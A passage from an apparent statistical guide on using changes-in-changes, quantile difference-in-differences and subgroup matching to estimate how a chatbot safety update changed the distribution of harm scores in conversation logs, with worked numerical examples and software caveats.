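C(y) = F₁₀(F₀₀⁻¹(F₀₁(y))).

In the example, F₀₁(y) is y/60. The comparison group's earlier score at that rank is 40 × y/60 = 2y/3, and the share of earlier treated scores below that is (2y/3)/20 = y/30. So without the update, the treated group's scores would have been spread evenly from 0 to 30.

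For example, the treated group's median score before the update was 10. In the comparison group, a score of 10 was at the 25th percentile before the update date, and the 25th percentile after that date was 15. The treated group's counterfactual median is therefore 15. Its actual median was 12, so the update lowered the median by 3 points. At the 90th percentile, the treated group's score before the update was 18, which gives a counterfactual of 27. The actual score was 21.6, so the effect was −5.4. The update lowered every quantile by a fifth relative to the counterfactual, even though the treated group's scores rose over the period.

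With real logs, the analyst doesn't need formulas for the distributions. For each earlier conversation in the treated group, a program finds the share of earlier comparison group scores at or below that conversation's score, then looks up the score at the same percentile in the later comparison group. The resulting scores estimate the counterfactual distribution.

Bhattacharjee, Li and Xue (2026), in *A Test for Treatment Heterogeneity under a Distributional Difference-in-Difference Framework*, reach the same map through optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement. On a single scale, the order-preserving map moves scores by the smallest total squared distance. They call the assumption that the treated group would have followed this map a distributional analogue of parallel trends.

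We cannot confirm from the four distributions that the order was preserved. The comparison group's scores would also have gone from 0–40 to 0–60 if the order had reversed completely, with the least risky conversations becoming the most harmful. The true map would then be 60 − 1.5y, and the treated group's counterfactual scores would run from 30 to 60, with a median of 45 instead of 15. A complete reversal is far-fetched, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the assumption about order.

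### Scores outside the comparison group's range

Suppose instead that the comparison group's scores had spread from 0 to 16 before the date and from 0 to 24 after it. The map would still multiply each score by 1.5, but only up to a score of 16. A fifth of the treated group's earlier conversations scored above 16, and the comparison group had no earlier conversations in that range. Athey and Imbens show that the data then determine the counterfactual distribution only within the range of the comparison group's later scores. The analyst could estimate quantile effects only up to the 80th percentile, which leaves out the highest-scoring fifth, the part that matters most for a safety update.

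The analyst can still bound the average effect. The missing conversations have a higher latent risk than any in the comparison group, so without the update they would have scored at least 24, and at most 100 if the scale ends there. The counterfactual mean then lies between 14.4 and 29.6. The actual mean was 12, so the average effect is between −2.4 and −17.6.

Difference-in-differences would give a single number here because it assumes the same change for every score, including scores that never occur in the comparison group. This extrapolation is risky if jailbreaks or other changes mostly affect the worst conversations.

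Software can detect this problem. *When the Average Hides the Action*, a tutorial for the Python package diff-diff, uses simulated data on customer spending. When the comparison sample omits the lowest and highest 15% of the market, the package warns that the data identify quantile effects only between about the 17th and the 99.6th percentile. It still prints estimates for the 5th, 10th and 15th percentiles, but without confidence intervals.

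### Predicting the effect on users who have not received the update

A developer that has updated only some accounts may want to know what the update would do for the rest. This requires an additional assumption from Athey and Imbens, that scores with the update also increase with latent risk and that a given level of risk produces the same score with the update in both groups.

The treated group's scores went from 0–20 to 0–24, so the map with the update takes an earlier score of y to 1.2y. A comparison conversation that scored 20 before the date would have scored 24 with the update and 30 without it. The map only covers earlier scores up to 20, and half of the comparison group's were higher. A developer that first releases an update to its lowest-risk users therefore learns little about how it would work for the highest-risk ones.

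### Why difference-in-differences gives a larger effect

The treated group's mean rose from 10 to 12 and the comparison group's rose from 20 to 30, so difference-in-differences gives an average effect of (12 − 10) − (30 − 20) = −8, compared with −3 from changes-in-changes.

In the lecture slides *Athey and Imbens (2006)*, Callaway (2025) describes both methods as adjusting the treated group's earlier scores for time. Difference-in-differences adds the comparison group's average change, 10 points, to every score. Changes-in-changes adds the comparison group's change at each score, which is 0 points for a score of 0, 5 points for a score of 10 and 10 points for a score of 20. Three quarters of the comparison group's average increase came from conversations that had scored above 20, and the treated group had no such conversations.

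Athey and Imbens derive the size of the error in a wage example with the same structure. If background changes multiply the effect of latent risk by 1 + γ, difference-in-differences is wrong by γ times the difference between the two groups' mean latent risks. Here γ is 0.5 and the mean latent risks, measured by the earlier score, are 10 and 20. The error is therefore 0.5 × (10 − 20) = −5, which is the gap between −3 and −8. An update that did nothing would have looked like a five-point improvement. In general, difference-in-differences makes an update to a lower-risk group look too good when harm is growing in this way and too bad when it is shrinking.

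The standard model behind difference-in-differences adds together a constant, a group effect, a period effect and a random term with the same distribution in every group and period. Under this model, without the update, each group's distribution of scores would shift between periods but keep its shape. The comparison group's range widened from 40 points to 60, which contradicts the model. An analyst interested only in the mean needs to assume only parallel trends, which here means that the treated group's mean would have risen by 10 points without the update. This is compatible with the data, but it is hard to see why a low-risk group would have gained as many points as a group with twice its average score.

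The two methods agree if every score in the comparison group changes by the same amount. If its range had moved from 0–40 to 10–50, both methods would have added 10 points to every earlier score in the treated group.

Adjusting for differences between units can change an estimate more than the choice between difference-in-differences and changes-in-changes. Sun and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025), in *On a Debiased and Semiparametric Efficient Changes-in-Changes Estimator*, re-examined whether mass shootings affected the Republican vote share in about 3,000 US counties between the presidential elections of 2004 and 2008. Without adjustment for differences between counties, difference-in-differences gave a fall of 2.60 percentage points and changes-in-changes a fall of 1.63. With adjustment, the falls were 0.56 and 0.47 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

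### Quantile difference-in-differences

An analyst who wants quantile effects could also apply difference-in-differences separately at each rank. This method, quantile difference-in-differences, adds the comparison group's change at a given percentile to the treated group's earlier score at the same percentile. The counterfactual score at rank q is

F₁₀⁻¹(q) + F₀₁⁻¹(q) − F₀₀⁻¹(q).

In the example this is 20q + 60q − 40q = 40q, so the counterfactual scores range from 0 to 40. The table below compares the three methods. In the difference-in-differences row, every entry except the mean effect relies on the full additive model.

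| Method | Counterfactual range | Effect at the median | Effect at the 90th percentile | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 10 to 30 | −8 | −6.4 | −8 |
| Quantile difference-in-differences | 0 to 40 | −8 | −14.4 | −8 |
| Changes-in-changes | 0 to 30 | −3 | −5.4 | −3 |

The first two methods always agree on the mean, because averaging the quantile formula over all ranks gives back the ordinary one.

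Quantile difference-in-differences and changes-in-changes match a treated conversation to different comparison conversations. For example, a treated conversation might have scored 18 before the update, at the 90th percentile of its group. Changes-in-changes matches it by score, to comparison conversations that also scored 18. These were at the comparison group's 45th percentile, which rose from 18 to 27 after the update date, an increase of 9. Quantile difference-in-differences matches it by percentile, to the comparison group's 90th percentile, which rose from 36 to 54, an increase of 18.

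Athey and Imbens give a model that would justify the second choice. In their model, the untreated score is the sum of two parts, one that depends on latent risk and the group, and another that depends on latent risk and the period. Latent risk is assumed to have the same distribution in both groups and both periods. The groups then have the same mix of latent risk under different conditions, so conversations can be compared across groups by rank.

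This could describe two products with similar customers but different filters, where a request that scores 36 in one product scores 18 in the other. Changes-in-changes is better suited to two groups of different people using the same model with the same safeguards, where a score of 18 indicates the same risk in either group. Even for the two products, adding the full background increase may be wrong, because a filter that halves every score would probably also halve that increase. The score of 18 would then rise by 9 points, as it does under changes-in-changes, rather than by 18.

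Quantile difference-in-differences can also give impossible answers. If the comparison group's range had shrunk from 0–40 to 0–10, the counterfactual score at rank q would be 20q + 10q − 40q = −10q. Every score would be negative, and the 90th percentile would lie below the median. Changes-in-changes would give a range of 0 to 5. An impossible answer does show the analyst that the model is wrong. But no set of continuous scores from two groups and two periods can contradict the basic changes-in-changes model, so its assumptions could fail without any sign in the data.

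Schindl and colleagues describe the two methods as different rules for extrapolation. They note that an analyst can see how far the two predictions differ but not which is right, and they suggest developing a formal way to choose between the methods or combine them. In the example, the predictions differ by 5 points at the median and by 9 at the 90th percentile. A gap of that size is worth reporting in the results unless the analyst has a good reason to think the groups differ in their users rather than their safeguards, or the reverse.

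### Changing the scale of the score

A harm score has no natural unit. One developer might report a classifier's probability, another its logarithm, and a third its square, to emphasise the worst scores. All three scores rank the conversations in the same order.

Changes-in-changes gives the same counterfactual distribution whether the analyst uses the original scores or a strictly increasing transformation of them, once the result is converted back to the original scale. If Y = h(U, T) and s is any strictly increasing function, then s(Y) = s(h(U, T)) is also strictly increasing in latent risk, so the assumptions hold on the new scale whenever they hold on the old one. The calculation only finds ranks and looks up scores, and rescaling doesn't change the ranks.

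Quantile difference-in-differences adds and subtracts scores, so its answer does depend on the scale. These are the two methods' estimates of the effect on the median, converted back to points:

| Scale used for the calculation | Changes-in-changes | Quantile difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | −3 | −8 |
| Logarithm of the score | −3 | −3 |
| Square of the score | −3 | −12.5 |

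The methods agree on the logarithmic scale because the background change in the example multiplies scores by 1.5, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Difference-in-differences on the logarithms therefore also gives the right answer, a 20% reduction, but the analyst would have to know in advance that background changes multiply scores.

The diff-diff tutorial shows how misleading the choice of scale can be. Its simulated loyalty programme raises spending by an average of $3.01, mostly among low spenders. Difference-in-differences estimates an increase of $0.22, indistinguishable from zero, when spending is measured in dollars, but a clearly significant increase of 14% when it is measured in logarithms. Changes-in-changes estimates an increase of $3.05. At the 90th percentile, where the true effect is close to zero, quantile difference-in-differences estimates a loss of $8.48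 when calculated in dollars and $2.84 in logarithms, while changes-in-changes estimates a loss of $0.39. The tutorial's data are designed to satisfy the assumptions of changes-in-changes, so these results are not evidence that the method would do as well on real data.

An average effect still depends on the scale, whichever method produces it. A fall from 90 to 87 and a fall from 5 to 2 count equally in a mean of points, but the second counts far more in a mean of logarithms. Quantile effects avoid this averaging, although their size still depends on the scale.

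### What a quantile effect implies about particular users

An effect of −5.4 at the 90th percentile does not by itself mean that the update lowered the scores of the users with the worst conversations by 5.4 points. To draw that conclusion, changes-in-changes needs an extra assumption, a form of rank invariance. Economists use that term in more than one way.

Callaway (2020), in *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data*, distinguishes two kinds of rank invariance. Rank invariance over time means that, without the treatment, each person would keep the same rank from one period to the next. Cross-sectional rank invariance means that, within a single period, each person would have the same rank with or without the treatment.

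Changes-in-changes assumes that higher latent risk produces higher untreated scores in both periods, but a particular user's latent risk can change. Someone in crisis in March may be asking for recipes in April, as long as opposite changes among other users keep the overall mix of latent risk the same. Athey and Imbens allow any correlation between a person's latent risks in the two periods. The counterfactual distribution is the same whether everyone keeps their rank or the ranks are completely reshuffled.

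Quantile effects don't show how the update changed individual conversations. In the example, the update lowers every quantile, yet up to 80% of conversations could have become *more* harmful. Suppose the update lowered the scores of the riskiest fifth, which would have been between 24 and 30, to between 0 and 4.8, and raised all the others, by 4.8 points for the least risky conversations and by progressively less for riskier ones. The treated group's scores would again spread evenly from 0 to 24, and every quantile effect would be the same as before. We can conclude from the data only that at least a fifth of the conversations improved, because a fifth would have scored above 24 and none did.

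Cross-sectional rank invariance would rule this out. Heckman, Smith and Clements showed in 1997 that this assumption lets one recover a person's unobserved outcome from the observed one, as *Potential Outcome Rankings for Counterfactual Decision Making* (2025) recounts. Under it, a treated conversation that scored 12, the median, would have scored 15, the counterfactual median, without the update.

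Callaway considers the assumption very strong, because it fails if the treatment swaps the ranks of even two people. It seems especially doubtful for safety updates. An update that teaches a model to direct people in crisis to a helpline might make some of the worst conversations among the safest, while barely affecting moderately harmful ones.

With panel data, an analyst could instead assume rank invariance over time, but the estimated effect for a given user may differ. Suppose a user's average score was 10 before the update and 14 after it. If users would have kept their ranks over time without the update, this user would have scored 15, so the effect is −1. Cross-sectional rank invariance instead assumes that the user would have had the same rank after the update date with or without the update. The user's 14 is at the 58th percentile of the treated group's actual scores, and the counterfactual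 score at that percentile is 17.5, so the effect is −3.5.

Callaway instead calculates bounds from three periods of panel data. The main assumption is that the relationship between people's untreated ranks in successive periods, whether strong or weak, stays the same. Callaway applied this method to US workers who lost their jobs during the Great Recession, which lowered their earnings by an average of 34%. With no assumption about ranks, the share who earned more than they would have in their old jobs could be anywhere from 0% to 81%. Callaway's assumption raises the lower bound to 10%. A developer with three months of scores for the same accounts could calculate similar bounds on the share of users for whom an update made things worse.

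Schindl and colleagues prove, without any of these assumptions, that individual effects must vary at least as much as the quantile effects do across ranks. In the example, the quantile effects have a variance of 3, so the individual effects have a standard deviation of at least 1.7 points. However, equal quantile effects do not prove equal individual effects. An update that turned every counterfactual score y into 30 − y would change the score of almost every conversation but leave the distribution unchanged, with an effect of zero at every rank.

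### When harm has several hidden causes

A single latent risk is a crude description of conversations. One conversation may be harmful because the user is in distress and another because the user is good at writing jailbreaks, and these traits may not combine into one ordering that holds in both periods.

Sun and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that the method can work without such an ordering. They let U be any collection of hidden factors, and the score need not rise steadily with any of them. For example, risk could be higher among both the youngest and the oldest users. They replace the ordering with what they call a distributional bridge, a single non-decreasing function γ such that γ(Y₀) has the same distribution as Y₁ for every value of U. Here Y₀ and Y₁ are the untreated scores before and after the date.

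The function γ then equals the quantile-quantile map k, and the formula for the counterfactual does not change. The condition is about distributions, so individual users can still change rank. Sun and Tchetgen Tchetgen assume panel data. With repeated cross-sections, the mix of hidden factors in each group would also have to stay stable.

In the running example, distressed users and jailbreakers could have quite different but overlapping score ranges. As long as background changes multiply both sets of scores by 1.5, the counterfactual is correct even if one group contains many more jailbreakers.

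The condition fails when background changes affect the two types differently. Suppose that before the update both types' scores were spread evenly from 0 to 20 in both groups. A new jailbreak then doubles the jailbreakers' scores but doesn't change the distressed users' scores. If jailbreakers make up 10% of the comparison group and 50% of the treated group, the treated group's 90th percentile would be 32 without any update. Changes-in-changes predicts about 19, because it applies the change seen in the comparison group, which has few jailbreakers. An update that did nothing would therefore appear to have raised the 90th percentile by 13 points.

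The original model and the distributional bridge both imply that, without the update, the quantile-quantile map would have been the same in both groups. Equivalently, the relationship between the two groups' ranks would have stayed the same over time. Sun and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that this simpler condition is enough for the calculation when scores are continuous. In the main example, the comparison group's 25th percentile equaled the treated group's median before the update (both were 10), and without the update the two would have been equal again afterward (both 15).

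Stated this way, the assumption does not refer to latent risk, but considering the hidden factors still helps the analyst judge whether it is plausible. If the analyst can label conversations by type, the assumption has to hold only within each type, and the analyst can use the jailbreakers in one group to estimate the counterfactual for those in the other.

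## Matching prompts and users into subgroups

Changes-in-changes assumes that each group's mix of latent risk stays the same over time, which is unlikely to hold for long in a chatbot's traffic. Some changes are visible in the logs, such as a rise in the share of prompts about self-harm or the arrival of users from a new country. An analyst can then divide the conversations into subgroups, estimate a counterfactual distribution in each one, and combine the results. This way, the method's assumptions have to hold only within each subgroup.

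Economists have faced the same problem. Sant'Anna and Xu (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes*, describe a study by Hong of how the file-sharing service Napster affected music sales, based on household surveys from 1996 to 2002. The first people to go online were younger, richer and more educated than those who followed. Many of the later internet users would have spent little on music anyway, so an analyst who ignored the change in who was online would attribute too much of the fall in spending to Napster.

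### A false rise in severe outputs

Suppose that ordinary prompts always draw scores spread evenly from 0 to 20, and high-risk prompts always draw scores spread evenly from 60 to 100. The update does nothing. Only the treated group's requests change:

| Share of high-risk prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 10% | 30% |
| Comparison group | 10% | 10% |

If an analyst pools all the prompts, the comparison group's distribution does not change, so the quantile-quantile map leaves every score as it was. The treated group's counterfactual distribution is therefore the same as its distribution before the update, with 10% of scores at 60 or above. The observed share after the update is 30%, so an update with no effect appears to have raised the share of severe outputs by 20 percentage points. The mean appears to rise by 14 points, from 17 to 31, and difference-in-differences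 gives the same false result. At the 80th percentile, the apparent effect is about +56, because the score at that rank came from an ordinary prompt before the update and comes from a high-risk prompt after it.

Now suppose the analyst treats the two kinds of prompt separately. The counterfactual scores run from 0 to 20 for ordinary prompts and from 60 to 100 for high-risk ones, as observed. Of the treated group's conversations after the update, 70% were ordinary and 30% high-risk. When the two distributions are combined in those proportions, 30% of counterfactual outputs are severe, and the estimated effect is zero at every rank.

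### The formula

Let x stand for a subgroup, and write F₁₀(y | x) for the share of the treated group's earlier conversations in that subgroup with scores up to y. The other distributions get the same notation. The counterfactual distribution within a subgroup comes from the usual formula:

C(y | x) = F₁₀(F₀₀⁻¹(F₀₁(y | x) | x) | x).

If w(x) is the share of the treated group's after-period conversations that belong to subgroup x, the counterfactual distribution for the whole group is

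C(y) = Σ w(x) C(y | x),

where the sum runs over all the subgroups. The analyst can count the weights directly in the logs.

The analyst has to average the distributions first and then find the quantiles. In the example, the 90th percentile is 18 for ordinary prompts and 96 for high-risk ones. The weighted average of the two is 41.4, a score that no conversation gets, while the 90th percentile of the combined distribution is 86.7.

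Because the assumptions about latent risk now apply within each subgroup, the sizes of the subgroups can change in both the treated and comparison groups. Background changes can also differ between subgroups. The reversed order of extremist propaganda and crash diets in the earlier example is not a problem if the analyst puts the two topics in separate subgroups.

However, the requirement on the range of scores is harder to meet with subgroups, because the comparison group's earlier scores must cover the range of the treated group's earlier scores in every subgroup. For example, a comparison group with a wide range of scores overall may still have only mild conversations about self-harm.

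### Which mix to average over

Weighting by the after-period mix gives the update's effect on the conversations the treated group had after receiving it, which is usually what a developer wants to report. Other weights give the effect on a different mix of conversations, and these effects differ whenever the update works better in some subgroups than in others.

Suppose the update lowers every score on high-risk prompts by 10 points and leaves scores on ordinary prompts unchanged. The mean effect is −3 points for the after-period mix, in which 30% of prompts are high-risk, and −1 point for the earlier mix, in which 10% are. The second figure is the mean effect the update would have had on last month's traffic. A developer planning a release to another set of users could use their mix instead, if it is willing to assume that the effect within each subgroup would be the same for them.

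The observed and counterfactual distributions must use the same mix, whichever one the analyst picks. The observed mean after this update is 28. If the analyst subtracts the counterfactual mean of 17, calculated with the earlier mix, the result is +11, which makes a helpful update look harmful. Some widely available software makes this comparison by default, as explained below.

### Choosing the features

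A feature is worth matching on if its distribution is changing or differs between the two groups, and if it is related to the level of harm or to how harm is changing. Topic is usually the first choice, since harm rates vary so much between topics. Language matters because jailbreaks circulate in particular languages and a grader may be stricter in some than in others. User type can separate new users from established ones, or free accounts from paid ones. Product matters when a voice app, a coding tool and a chat window have different instructions or filters. The number of turns before the scored reply can matter because a model may behave differently late in a long conversation.

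Choosing features by how well they predict the score before the update can miss the ones that matter most. The tutorial for the Python package diff-diff includes a simulated programme that raises an engagement index by exactly 6 points. The treated customers have on average 0.8 years more tenure than the others. Each year of tenure adds only 1.2 points to the index at the start, so an analyst who looked only at the starting scores might well leave tenure out. By the end, each year adds 6 points, because engagement grows faster among long-standing customers. Without matching on tenure, changes-in-changes gives an estimate of 9.38, with a confidence interval from 8.32 to 10.45. With tenure included, the estimate is 6.53, and the interval, from 5.35 to 7.70, contains the true value.

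Topic labels usually come from a classifier, and its errors can leave some bias after matching. If the classifier in the main example labels a third of high-risk prompts as ordinary, matching reduces the false rise in severe outputs from 20 points to about 7. The analyst should run the same version of the classifier on both periods, since a new version could label the same prompts differently.

### How fine to make the cells

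Narrower subgroups make the assumptions more believable because their conversations are more alike. But the number of subgroups grows quickly. Eight topics, five languages, three types of user, two products and four bands of conversation length make 960 subgroups, each of which needs four samples. A million conversations would leave an average of 260 per sample, so the 99th percentile in each would depend on the two or three highest scores.

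In small cells, treated conversations can also score outside the comparison group's range, where the map does not apply. If a cell contains ten earlier comparison conversations, about one in eleven treated conversations will score above all of them even when the two groups have the same score distribution.

A sensible approach is to start with the one or two features whose mix has changed most and add others only if they change the result. If splitting topics by language barely changes the estimate, grouping by topic alone is probably good enough. If the estimate keeps changing with each split, there is reason to distrust every version, because another feature, perhaps one nobody recorded, might change it again.

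### Cells that are empty in one period

Sant'Anna and Xu require every combination of features to have some minimum chance of appearing in three of the four samples: the treated group's earlier one and both of the comparison group's. Real logs often fail this test, for example when a developer launches a product or a news story creates a new topic. What the analyst can do depends on which sample is missing:

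- If the treated group has no conversations in a subgroup after the update, its weight is zero and the analyst can ignore it.
- If the treated group has none before the update, there are no earlier scores to convert. The analyst can merge the subgroup with a similar one or leave it out.
- If the comparison group has none in one of the periods, there is no map for that subgroup. The analyst can borrow the map from a broader set of comparison conversations. For self-harm prompts in Portuguese, this could be self-harm prompts in all languages, on the assumption that background changes affected them alike.

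Leaving out a subgroup changes what is being estimated, so the analyst should say what share of conversations the estimate covers. The analyst can also calculate bounds for the whole group. Suppose that 5% of the after-period conversations belong to subgroups with no earlier match, and that the counterfactual share of severe outputs in the other 95% is 10%. The overall counterfactual share then lies between 9.5% and 14.5%. The bounds are much less informative for the worst conversations. The group's counterfactual 99th percentile could be as low as the 98.9th percentile of the matched conversations or as high as the top of the scale.

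### Features that the update can change

An analyst should not match on anything the update may have altered, such as whether the model refused. Suppose that refused high-risk prompts score from 0 to 10 and answered ones from 60 to 100, and that the update raises the refusal rate for these prompts from 20% to 60%. Their mean score falls from 65 to 35. If the analyst matches refusals with refusals and answers with answers, the estimated effect is zero, because scores within each group have not changed.

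Economists call such features bad controls. Karim and Webb (2026), in *Good Controls Gone Bad*, repeat the standard advice to exclude them and to use features that never change or that researchers measured before the treatment. They add that repeated cross-sections usually lack those earlier measurements. The choice depends on whether the update could have affected the feature, so earlier values are not always better. In a study of cardiac arrests, for example, a person's age at the start of the study would miss the added risk from growing older, whereas current age would capture it and cannot be changed by the treatment.

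A user's country, the plan they were on before the update, and the text of their first prompt are usually safe to match on, though the first prompt has one complication discussed below. Follow-up messages are not, because a user who meets a refusal may rephrase the request, argue or leave. For the same reason, a topic classifier should not use the whole transcript. If it uses the replies, a conversation about overdoses might move from "drugs" to "crisis support" only because the new model gave a helpline number.

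The number of turns before the scored reply is a borderline variable for matching, because the update may affect it. The updated model wrote the earlier replies too, and a model that refuses more often may have shorter conversations. An analyst can avoid the problem by scoring only the first reply, but this misses harm that develops over many turns. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate the effect with and without matching on length, and treat a large gap between the two estimates as a warning that the result depends on this choice.

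An update can change even the first prompts that users send. Zhao and colleagues suspected that people who met refusals in the WildChat logs stopped sending toxic requests. Suppose that after an update, the scores for each kind of prompt stay the same but the share of high-risk requests falls from 10% to 5%. Matching on the type of prompt gives an effect of zero. The pooled analysis gives a fall of 5 percentage points in the share of severe outputs, which is correct only if the update caused the fall in requests, rather than something else such as the summer holidays.

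The analyst can report the effect both overall and within subgroups, together with the change in the share of high-risk prompts in each group. If that share falls only in the treated group, starting on the day of the update, this suggests that the update changed what people ask. In that case, the effect within subgroups describes how the model responds to a given kind of prompt, which may be only part of the update's effect.

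### Methods for many features

Exact cells become impractical when there are many features or when some, such as account age, are continuous. Ishihara (2020), in *Panel Data Quantile Regression for Treatment Effect Models*, argues that changes-in-changes has been applied in few studies because there was no practical way to include such features, and reviews several proposals. Athey and Imbens themselves suggested a linear adjustment, Melly and Santangelo proposed quantile regressions in 2015, and Kottelenberg and Lehrer used propensity weighting in 2017. Sun and Tchetgen Tchetgen have since added an estimator based on machine learning.

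| Method | Works with repeated cross-sections? | What it assumes about the features |
|---|---|---|
| Exact cells | Yes | Nothing beyond the basic assumptions within each cell |
| Athey and Imbens's linear adjustment | Yes | A feature adds the same number of points to every score |
| Melly and Santangelo's quantile regressions | Yes | Each percentile of the score is a linear function of the features |
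| Propensity weighting | Yes | One quantile-quantile map fits the whole weighted sample |
| Sun and Tchetgen Tchetgen's debiased estimator | No, it needs panel data | The features come from before the update; their relation to the score can take any form |

The linear adjustment removes the average effect of each feature from the scores and applies changes-in-changes to what is left. Ishihara notes two conditions for this. The effect of a feature must not depend on the unobserved factor, here latent risk, and the features must be unrelated to that factor within each group. The main example breaks the first condition, because the scores of high-risk prompts are higher than those of ordinary prompts and twice as spread out.

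**Quantile regressions** predict a chosen percentile of the score from the features, whereas an ordinary regression predicts the average. Melly and Santangelo fit many of them to describe the whole distribution of scores for any combination of features. The program then converts each earlier treated score as usual, except that it uses the predicted distributions for comparison conversations with the same features. If the only features are labels for every possible cell, this is essentially the same as using exact cells. With continuous features, the linear form lets estimates for sparse cells draw on data from other cells, but that form can be wrong. The result then also depends on the scale of the score, because if the score's percentiles are linear in the features, the percentiles of its logarithm generally are not.

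Melly's *Stata: The changes-in-changes model with covariates* provides a command that implements this estimator. Other programs use a simplified version. According to diff-diff's *Source code for diff_diff.changes_in_changes*, both this package and version 1.3.1 of the R package qte average over the treated group's features from *before* the treatment, while Melly and Santangelo average over those from after it. The programs then compare the result with the unadjusted after-period scores. In the main example, they would therefore still report a false rise of about 14 points in the mean, even with the type of prompt included as a feature. The package's own guidance recommends adding covariates when composition has changed, but this does not help when the change is in the treated group's mix. (It worked in the tenure example because the two groups differed from each other and neither changed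 over time.)

The R package has since moved to version 2.0.0. Callaway's manual, *Package 'qte'*, describes a function that accepts features with either panel data or repeated cross-sections, but does not specify which mix the function uses. An analyst can find out by running any such program on simulated data like those in the main example. A correct program should give a mean effect close to zero.

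The simplified version has a second weakness that matters for rare harms. It fits regressions only for the 1st to the 99th percentiles, and its lookup rule normally assigns no conversation a rank above the 98th. The worst 1% of conversations with given features therefore all get the same counterfactual score, at about the 98th percentile for conversations with those features. As a result, an update that did nothing could appear to have made the most extreme outputs worse. The warning diff-diff gives about scores outside the predicted range would not catch this problem, because it appears only when more than 10% of the treated group's earlier scores fall outside the range predicted for their features, and about 2% would be expected to do so anyway.

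**Propensity weighting.** A propensity score is the estimated probability that a conversation with given features belongs to a particular group. When the mix changes, the analyst needs scores that cover all four samples. The treated group's after-period sample is the target. Each conversation in the other three samples gets a weight equal to the probability that a conversation with its features comes from the target sample, divided by the probability that it comes from its own sample. In the main example, with samples of equal size, the treated group's earlier high-risk conversations get a weight of 3 and its earlier ordinary ones a weight of 0.78. The weighted sample then has 30% high-risk prompts, and the false rise disappears. A conventional propensity score distinguishes only the treated group from the comparison group, so it leaves the treated group's earlier conversations unweighted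 and the false rise remains.

Weighting gives both groups the same mix of subgroups, but the map is still calculated from the pooled data. Suppose that after weighting, half of each sample concerns topic A and half topic B. Before the update date, the comparison group's scores were spread evenly from 0 to 20 on both topics, while the treated group's were spread evenly from 0 to 10 on A and from 0 to 20 on B. A new jailbreak then doubles the scores for topic A only. Without the update, no treated conversation would have scored above 20, but the pooled map predicts that 12.5% would have. An update that did nothing would therefore appear to have eliminated scores above 20. Calculating a separate map for each topic avoids this error.

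Sun and Tchetgen Tchetgen's debiased estimator uses machine learning to find how the map depends on the features. In their simulations, the program divides the data into five parts, trains random forests on four, and applies the learned map to the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. It also checks the map against the comparison group and corrects the estimate if, for example, the map predicts later scores that are too high for comparison accounts that resemble the treated ones. With 500 to 2,000 units, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average effect about 94% of the time, compared with 81% to 87% without the correction. The simulations tested the average effect but not the extreme quantiles, though the theory covers both.

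This estimator needs a score for the same unit in both periods. A developer could use each account's average or worst score in a month, but WildChat's logs would not support this. Accounts opened after the update have no earlier score, so the estimate leaves out any effect on new users. Even when the accounts are the same, their users may bring riskier problems to the chatbot in December than in August, and features recorded before the update cannot capture this change.

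For a first study with conversation logs, exact cells defined by topic and one other feature seem the best choice. The analyst can check every cell by hand, use the right weights and keep the top of the distribution intact.

### What a changing mix does to average effects

Sant'Anna and Xu analyze in detail how to interpret average effects estimated by difference-in-differences from repeated cross-sections when the mix of features changes. Many standard methods adjust for features but assume that the mix is the same in both periods, which lets them pool the features from both. If the mix has changed, these methods estimate the average effect for the pooled mix instead of the after-period mix. The bias is the difference between these two averages.

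In the earlier example, the update lowers high-risk scores by 10 points and doesn't change ordinary ones. With samples of equal size, the treated group's pooled high-risk share is 20%, so a standard method estimates an average effect of −2 points, while the average effect on the after-period mix is −3. If the update had lowered every score by the same amount, the two averages would have been equal. A change in the mix therefore biases these methods only if the effect also varies with the features that changed. This doesn't hold if the analyst ignores the features altogether, as the false rise of 14 points shows.

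Their simulations, which used 5,000 datasets of 1,000 observations each, show how large the bias can be. The true effect was 4.31. A standard method overestimated it by 4.43 on average, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 0.9% of the datasets. The method that allows for a changing mix had almost no bias, and its intervals contained the true value in 94.9% of the datasets. Its intervals were 5.3 points wide, compared with 3.9 for the standard method, so the standard method would have looked more precise despite its bias. Two common regressions did even worse, giving estimates with the wrong sign on average.

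Allowing for a changing mix costs some precision when the mix has in fact stayed the same. If a share λ of the data comes from after the update, a share π comes from the treated group, and V is the variance of the effect across the treated group's subgroups, the variance of the estimate (multiplied by the sample size) rises by

V × (1 − λ) / (πλ).

If the high-risk share in the example had been 20% in all four samples, V would be 16. With samples of equal size, the variance of the best possible estimate would rise by about 4%, which widens the confidence interval by about 2%. With nine times as many conversations from before the update as from after it, the variance would rise by about 12%. These increases are small compared with the possible bias, at least when the scores within each subgroup vary as much as they do here. These formulas apply to means, and the increase in variance for a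 99th percentile could be quite different.

Sant'Anna and Xu also propose a test that estimates the average effect with and without assuming a stable mix, then divides the squared difference by its estimated variance. A result above 3.84 is evidence, at the usual 5% level, that the change in the mix has biased the standard estimate. The test detected this bias in more than 99% of the simulated datasets. When they applied it to a study of how a tariff cut affected corruption in trade between South Africa and Mozambique, they found no significant difference, and their estimates were close to the original ones.

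They warn against using the test to decide which of the two estimates to report, because doing so makes the usual confidence intervals unreliable. A chatbot's mix is almost certain to change, so it is better to allow for the change from the start. This rules out some familiar software. Karim and Webb list the standard regression and every version of a popular estimator by Callaway and Sant'Anna among the methods that cannot generally handle a changing mix.

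A reassuring test result does not justify pooling the prompts for changes-in-changes. In the main example, the update has no effect on either kind of prompt, so both estimates that the test compares would be close to zero, even though the treated group's high-risk share tripled. A table of each subgroup's share by group and period would show this change.

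## Which changes in the prompts the method survives and which break it

Matching cannot adjust for changes that the logs don't record. Within a subgroup such as English prompts about self-harm, people may become more persistent or better at phrasing a request while every label stays the same. That would change the mix of latent risk, which the standard changes-in-changes model assumes is stable.

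Some of these changes don't break the method, because it only requires the quantile-quantile map to be the same in both groups when there is no update. Akbari and Kiyavash (2024), in *Non-linear Triple Changes Estimator for Targeted Policies*, call this condition "no drift". It holds if the mix of latent risk stays the same or changes in the same way in both groups.

### The same change in both groups

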